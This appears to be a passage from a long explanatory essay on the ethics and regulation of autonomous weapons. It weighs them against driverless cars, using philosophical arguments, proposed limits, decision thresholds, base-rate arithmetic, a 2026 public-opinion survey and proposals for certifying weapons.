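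Part of Asaro's argument concerns what the law requires of a soldier. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidelines, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is intended to help one side in the conflict against the other. A man firing a rifle from his doorway may be fighting for one side or defending his family from looters. Software might detect the rifle and even predict where the bullets will go, but whether he is a lawful target depends on why he is firing. Asaro concludes that the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, take interpretation to apply and were written for people who can interpret them.

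He also compares killing in war with a court's judgement. A defendant has a right to question whether a rule fits the case, and a computer that applied the rule automatically would remove that right even if it made fewer errors than a judge. The comparison is imperfect because nobody on a battlefield gets a hearing before a soldier shoots. Soldiers also often have no time to deliberate. Asaro replies that a rushed or badly informed person "may be no better than an automaton", and that armies should not lower the standard to match what such a person can do. Some attacks that people approve would therefore also fail his standard, including those that followed the 20-second reviews Israeli officers described.

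Accountability is a weaker ground for treating weapons differently. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* warned that nobody might be answerable for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. The same problem can arise after a self-driving car crash. Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control* examines the criminal responsibility of programmers for both self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, using the death of Elaine Herzberg as one of its cases. Legislators have begun to address the problem for cars by giving companies duties and requiring insurance. Governments could do something similar for weapons, though a family would find it much harder to bring a claim against a foreign army than against a carmaker.

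Human Rights Watch also claimed that autonomous weapons could not comply with the laws of war. Anderson and Waxman objected that this assumes a great deal about what technology will be able to do far into the future. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect Asaro's argument, which would still apply to a machine that never misidentified anyone.

Other critics appeal to dignity and hold that killing someone respectfully, if that is possible, requires recognising the target as a person, which a machine cannot do. Cruise missiles and artillery shells can't do this either, and *Robots and Respect*, a 2016 reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. But a person at least decides where a shell should land, whereas a weapon that searches a town for people may kill someone nobody considered.

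The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* adds that people can feel mercy and may choose not to kill even when they are allowed to. If soldiers sometimes hold fire on an enemy who is washing or asleep, a machine that attacks every lawful target, and only lawful targets, will kill more people than the soldiers would.

### Would the same objection condemn driverless cars?

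In their 2015 paper *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser identify two common faults in objections to autonomous weapons. Some objections depend on technical defects that engineers might fix. Others would apply equally to driverless cars, which most people welcome. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) summarises both faults.

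They tried to construct an objection with neither fault. They imagined a sociopathic soldier who obeys orders, attacks only lawful targets and uses no more force than the law allows, but does not care about the suffering he causes. They argued that if it would be wrong to send him to war, it is also wrong to send a machine, because neither can act for moral reasons. This objection would remain even if better sensors made the machine's decisions as good as a human soldier's.

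Like an autonomous weapon, a driverless car cannot act for moral reasons, yet it might have to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting another. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, reports that Purves and his co-authors responded to this comparison by pointing to two differences. People build cars for a peaceful purpose, and lethal choices arise only rarely and by accident in driving, while an autonomous weapon exists to make such choices and will make them continually.

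Dombrovszki rejects both parts. He argues that killing enemy combatants is lawful, so a fair comparison should count only the civilians each machine kills by accident, which makes the difference in frequency much smaller. He also argues that an army fighting a just war uses weapons to protect innocent people and restore peace, which is as good a purpose as safer traffic. Finally, he doubts that individual soldiers need the right intentions if their commanders have them.

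His point about counting assumes what he needs to prove. If it matters that someone who kills does so for good reasons, it matters for lawful killings too. But frequency is a poor way to distinguish the cars from the weapons. Tens of millions of driverless cars could together face more lethal choices than a few hundred weapons, and Purves and his co-authors do not state how many such choices would be too many.

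Cars and weapons differ more clearly in purpose. An engineer can try to build a car that never kills anyone, and would regard every death as a defect. Nobody can build an anti-personnel weapon with that aim, even for a just war, because the weapon achieves its purpose by killing. Killing is therefore central to the weapon's task and incidental to the car's. This difference does not explain why a machine without moral reasons may make a choice that incidentally kills a pedestrian, since the victim dies in both cases.

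Purves and his co-authors partly conceded this. They wrote that "it is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar", and that they could accept a conclusion that ruled out driverless cars as well. They also regarded their objection as a strong reason against such weapons, but one that large enough benefits could outweigh. This brings them closer to Anderson and colleagues. If driverless cars are acceptable because they save enough lives, an autonomous weapon that saved enough lives might be acceptable too, and the dispute is again about how well the weapon works.

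*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022), a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, points out that real soldiers sometimes kill for bad reasons, such as hatred or revenge. A machine that cannot act for a bad reason may therefore be preferable to a soldier who will probably act for a good one but might not.

### What a blurred boundary proves

People who argue from the continuum often run together three claims:

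- The technology has no sharp boundary between automated and autonomous.
- The two ends of the scale do not really differ.
- Nobody can write a workable rule that divides them.

Drink-driving laws show that the claim about the technology can be true while the other two are false. Alcohol impairs drivers gradually. The limit in England and Wales is 80 milligrams in 100 millilitres of blood, but the brain does not suddenly change at that level. A sober driver is still very different from one who can barely stand. The exact limit is partly arbitrary, as Scotland's lower limit of 50 suggests, but police and courts can apply either one.

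Weapons law also sets limits on technologies that vary by degree. Lasers range from harmless pointers to devices that destroy the eye, and soldiers use many of them to measure distance or guide munitions. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Anderson and colleagues mention, bans only those specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Governments based the rule on the weapon's purpose, so they did not need to find the power level at which a laser becomes a blinding weapon.

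Anderson and colleagues argue that nobody could enforce a limit on weapon autonomy, which is a better objection than the lack of a clear line between levels of autonomy. A police officer can measure alcohol with a breath test, but no instrument measures autonomy, and a software update could remove a human veto overnight. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rivals, but a less serious one for a government's rules for its own forces, because the government can inspect its own software and records.

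Rules can also use features that are easier to check. Zając (2022), in *Beyond Deadlock*, opposes a general ban but proposes renewable moratoria of several years on particular kinds of autonomous weapon. One would bar autonomous weapons from targeting people but allow attacks on tanks, warships and aircraft. A soldier can become an unlawful target mid-battle by surrendering or being wounded, and a machine may not detect this. Most military vehicles, however, remain lawful targets even after the crew gives up, and ships surrender in ways a machine can recognise. Zając thinks armies would keep most of the military advantage of autonomous weapons, because it comes mainly from destroying equipment.

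He would also stop weapons from learning during combat, since nobody would have tested the new behaviour, and ban weapons small enough to smuggle easily. His proposals restrict what a weapon may attack, how large it must be and whether its software may change, but they do not settle where autonomy begins. An inspector can measure a weapon's size, but a rule about targets is harder to verify. Wreckage can still reveal what a weapon was searching for, as it did with the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia.

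### The slippery slope as a mechanism

Asaro lists protection against slippery slopes among the benefits of a ban. Taken as logic, a slippery-slope argument is weak, because accepting one step never forces anyone to accept the next. It becomes a serious prediction if it includes a mechanism by which each step makes the next more likely. Armed forces have several:

- **Cost.** Software that marks a lorry for a pilot can also lock on to it, so most of the money for the next step has already been spent.
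- **Comparison.** Officials compare a new weapon with the one already in service, and never with the arrangement of 30 years ago.
- **Lost capacity.** An army that cuts its targeting staff from thousands to dozens cannot easily go back to careful review.
- **Competition.** A faster weapon on one side gives the other side a reason to remove its own delays.

Bode and Watts's account of air defence, in which a shrinking human role came to seem normal, mainly describes the effect of comparison.

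A series of small steps does not by itself show that the earlier steps led to the later ones. Ukraine and Russia moved from remote piloting to terminal guidance and then to drones that recognise targets, but jamming gave them an independent reason for each step, so they might have taken the later steps without the earlier ones. To confirm a slippery slope, researchers would have to show that an earlier step changed a later decision when the threat and the technology were the same.

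Researchers could compare similar forces, only some of which had adopted an early form of automation, and check whether those forces later accepted shorter reviews or looser definitions of human control. Internal documents in which officials justified a new weapon by its similarity to the last one would also help. In an experiment, researchers could ask half of a group of officers to judge a fully autonomous weapon directly, and the other half to judge it after considering the sequence of alert, veto and permission by exception. If the second group approved it much more often, the sequence would be affecting their judgement.

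Armed forces that stopped automating or reversed course would be some of the evidence against the slippery slope. BMW and Mercedes-Benz went back from conditional to partial automation when too few customers wanted it, and the US Air Force withdrew Patriot batteries' authority to fire after they had killed allied airmen. In both cases, the decision-makers felt the consequences of continuing. An army feels them much less when its mistakes kill civilians on the other side, so it is probably least likely to reverse course in those cases, even though restraint is most needed there.

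### Differences between a road and a battlefield

Gradual automation might be harmless in cars even if it leads to something dangerous in weapons. Whether cars are a good precedent depends on how driving differs from fighting.

Every traffic death is a failure, so engineers and regulators can judge a driving system largely by whether fewer people die. An army that kills more people may be failing or succeeding, so someone has to establish who the dead were and whether the attack was lawful before judging its weapons. This difference disappears when the target is an incoming missile, because the defenders do not intend to kill anyone.

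A car that cannot interpret a scene can usually stop, and a weapon that is searching for targets can hold fire. A gun defending a ship cannot safely wait, because the delay can kill the crew. The case for removing the human decision is therefore strongest in defence and weakest in planned attacks, where waiting often does little harm.

Consent only partly separates cars from weapons. Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but Elaine Herzberg never agreed to take part in Uber's test. Pedestrians have some influence, because the government that licenses the cars is accountable to them, and they may benefit from safer roads. Villagers near a front line have no vote in the country that approved the weapon used there. Soldiers accept that the enemy may attack them, but Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that soldiers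 accept this only from other people, who can understand the value of a life. It is hard to know whether most soldiers would agree that they set this condition.

The clearest difference between cars and weapons is that weapons are used against an enemy who tries to deceive them. Other drivers make mistakes, but very few try to make a car misread the road. Dombrovszki argues that city traffic is as hard to interpret as a battlefield, since a car must interpret a police officer's hand signals and handle drivers who break the rules. He accepts that armies use camouflage and deception, but thinks everyone wants a clear distinction between civilians and combatants. Civilians do want this, but a fighter hiding among them will look for whatever makes the software classify him as harmless. The side using the software may respond by loosening its criteria for targets, which puts civilians at greater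 risk.

Deception also makes test results outdated. The effectiveness of emergency braking changes slowly, so PARTS could measure it from years of police reports. Wars are rarer than car journeys, their conditions differ, and the army that fired controls most of the records. After a strike on a house, that army may never find out whether the people inside were fighters. Designers of targeting software therefore get much less reliable feedback on their mistakes than carmakers do.

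Finally, driving has no close equivalent to proportionality, the legal duty to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Dombrovszki calls this a computational task that machines should do better than people. He is probably right about part of it, since software can estimate how many people a blast would kill. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it can change quickly. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage at noon and almost none at one o'clock, after the enemy's tanks have crossed. A commander can set a limit on civilian deaths in advance, but that limit will be wrong whenever the advantage changes.

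### How sure a machine should be before it acts

A simple calculation shows how the harm from each kind of mistake affects the decision to brake or fire. Let *p* be the probability that action is warranted, *F* the harm from acting when it is not, and *M* the harm from failing to act when it is.

- Expected cost of acting: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- Expected cost of not acting: *p* × *M*

Acting has the lower expected loss when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, so the rule is to act when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). The values of *F* and *M* in the table are illustrative.

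| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly (*F*) | Cost of wrongly not acting (*M*) | Act when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car brakes for a possible pedestrian | 1 | 100 | About 1% |
| A ship's gun fires at a fast object near an airline route | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| A soldier fires at a person who seems to be shooting at comrades | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| A weapon fires at a person who poses no immediate threat | 100 | 1 | About 99% |

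Given these relative harms, a car should brake even if it is probably wrong about the danger. A weapon that applied the same threshold to people would fire even at someone 98% likely to be innocent. Designers may therefore be able to reuse a car's camera and recognition software in a weapon, but not the level of confidence at which the car acts.

The threshold also depends on the situation. If a ship's gun fires by mistake far from any friendly or civilian aircraft, it wastes some ammunition, so its threshold could be as low as the car's. The same gun with the same software should have a much higher threshold near an airport.

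The rule leaves out the option of waiting for more information, which is often the best choice when a drone can circle for another ten minutes. Someone also has to choose the numbers, and an army may give the lives of foreign civilians less weight than they deserve. The law does not use this formula, and it favours restraint in case of doubt. For Asaro, no value of *p* would be high enough, because he objects to the machine making the decision at all.

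### Why 99% accuracy may not be enough

Accuracy is easy to confuse with *p*. Suppose a weapon searches an area with 10,000 people, of whom 1 in 100 is a lawful target, and its software correctly classifies 99% of the lawful targets and 99% of everyone else.

| | Lawful targets | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People in the area | 100 | 9,900 |
| People the software marks as targets | 99 | 99 |

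Half of the 198 people the software marks are not lawful targets, so *p* is 50% for anyone it marks. That is far above the 1% at which the car in the earlier table should brake, but far below the 99% required for firing at a person who poses no immediate threat. To reach 99% in this area, the software could wrongly mark only one of the 9,900 people who are not lawful targets, an error rate of about 0.01%.

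A human check could make a large difference, but almost all of its value depends on the reviewer's independence. If a reviewer also classifies 99% of each group correctly and makes unrelated mistakes, about 98 of the 99 lawful targets would remain on the list, along with only one person who isn't, making the list 99% correct. But a reviewer who relies on the software's label will repeat its mistakes, and if the reviewer approves everything, half the list will still be wrong.

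The share of correct marks depends as much on where the software is used as on the software itself. If half the people in an area were lawful targets, as might be true along a trench that civilians had left long ago, the same software would mark 4,950 targets and 50 other people, so 99% of its marks would be correct. A search for tanks is also more accurate for this reason, because few tanks belong to civilians. Restricting targets and areas can therefore improve a weapon's accuracy more than years of work on its sensors. Designers of parking systems found the same when they limited driverless cars to one garage.

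### Which weapons resemble cars

Some military systems fit the precedent of cars fairly well, and others do not fit it at all.

| Military case | Closest match in cars | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS, or a veto on attacks against listed hospitals | Emergency braking | A mistaken veto can endanger soldiers who need the attack |
| Phalanx firing at missiles, far from other aircraft | Emergency braking | An enemy can send decoys, and doing nothing is not safe |
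| Terminal guidance to a tank that a pilot has chosen | A car driving to a destination that a person has set | The scene can change after the pilot's decision, and the pilot may lose contact |
| A brief search for tanks or radars in a small area | Driverless parking in one garage | Nobody can keep civilians out |
| Patriot in automatic mode in crowded airspace | Emergency braking, but with a very costly false alarm | A mistake can kill everyone on an aircraft |
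| Software that lists people for an officer to approve | Partial automation | The officer may never learn which approvals were wrong |
| A weapon that searches a populated area for people | None | Killing is the purpose, lawful targets are rare, and they try to avoid recognition |

In the good matches between cars and weapons, either the machine prevents harm or a person has already chosen an object whose identity is fairly certain. Targeting software also closely matches partial automation in cars, but this is a reason for caution. Partial automation has shown that people are bad at supervising a reliable machine, and it has not clearly reduced crashes beyond what emergency braking achieves by itself.

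Cars are therefore a precedent for delegating some weapon functions to machines, including several that run without a person approving them, but they offer very little support for letting a machine decide which people to kill, because most of what makes automation work on the road is missing from that decision.

### What people in nine countries accept

Public opinion seems to follow some of the same distinctions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reported a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and each group ranged from less to more machine independence.

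| | Without lethal force | With lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a human decision | Analyses satellite images to find supply routes | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Makes recommendations during combat | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests options for attack |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

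In every country, people were more accepting of the non-lethal uses, and the system that destroyed enemy units by itself had the least support of the six. The drop in support from systems that recommended an action to systems that acted alone was also larger when the use was lethal. Even so, average support for the autonomous lethal system fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described it as a defence system, so people might be less willing to accept a weapon that searches for targets.

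The results give some support to the prediction that trust in civilian technology will carry over to weapons. People who thought AI was good for society supported its military uses more, by 0.45 points on the scale for each extra point of perceived benefit. This was the strongest link the researchers found, much stronger than the link with a general willingness to use military force. But the questions about benefits were about things like economic growth and crisis management, not cars, and a single survey cannot show that one attitude caused the other.

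The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions predicted opposition to the autonomous lethal system but was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses. Many people therefore seem to apply something like Asaro's view to one kind of weapon but not to military AI in general. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, perhaps because they feared that rivals would develop them first.

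The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have had much more direct experience of these weapons. It also measured what people accept, which may differ from what is right. If acceptance grows with every useful gadget, as Anderson and colleagues expect, it may be a poor guide to where the limit should be.

### Certifying the weapon instead of controlling each attack

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would judge weapons more the way regulators judge cars. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she calls meaningful human control ill-defined and proposes replacing it with "meaningful human certification" at two levels. A senior decision maker would certify that a target is lawful and under what conditions, and rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than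 people can.

Her examples show that a person close to the attack may do little to prevent mistakes. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the bomb hit the coordinates that intelligence officers had supplied. A pilot could hardly have corrected such bad planning. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq, who identified their targets themselves and under pressure, mistook two of their own army's helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board.

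Cummings thought that guided missiles already met her standard against buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. She did not think any weapon met it against moving targets, because image-recognition software failed unpredictably when familiar objects appeared at unusual angles. She argued that armies would be obliged to use any weapon that proved clearly better than people. She also wanted to end the American policy of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents, to give them a stronger reason to test thoroughly.

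Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, and armies now use some of the weapons she considered premature. The proposal is still attractive because it sets a standard that someone can fail, whereas an army can usually claim human control by putting a person at a screen. It also places the important human decisions before the attack, when there is time to think.

But "better than people" is an incomplete standard. In the area with 10,000 people, software that was right 99% of the time might outperform every available soldier and still be wrong about half the people it marked. Patriot performed well on test ranges but later shot down allied aircraft in crowded skies. A certificate would have to specify the place and mix of people for which the result holds, much as Germany approves a driverless car for a particular operating area.

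Testing to the necessary standard would also be slow. By the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.01%, the rate needed in the same example, testers would need about 30,000 trials in which the weapon wrongly marked no one. They would have to repeat much of this work after a major software update, or after the enemy found a new way to blend in with civilians. Certification is therefore practical for a missile aimed at a bridge, and perhaps for a weapon that recognises tanks, but the test results for a weapon that searches for people among civilians could be out of date before the army finished testing it.
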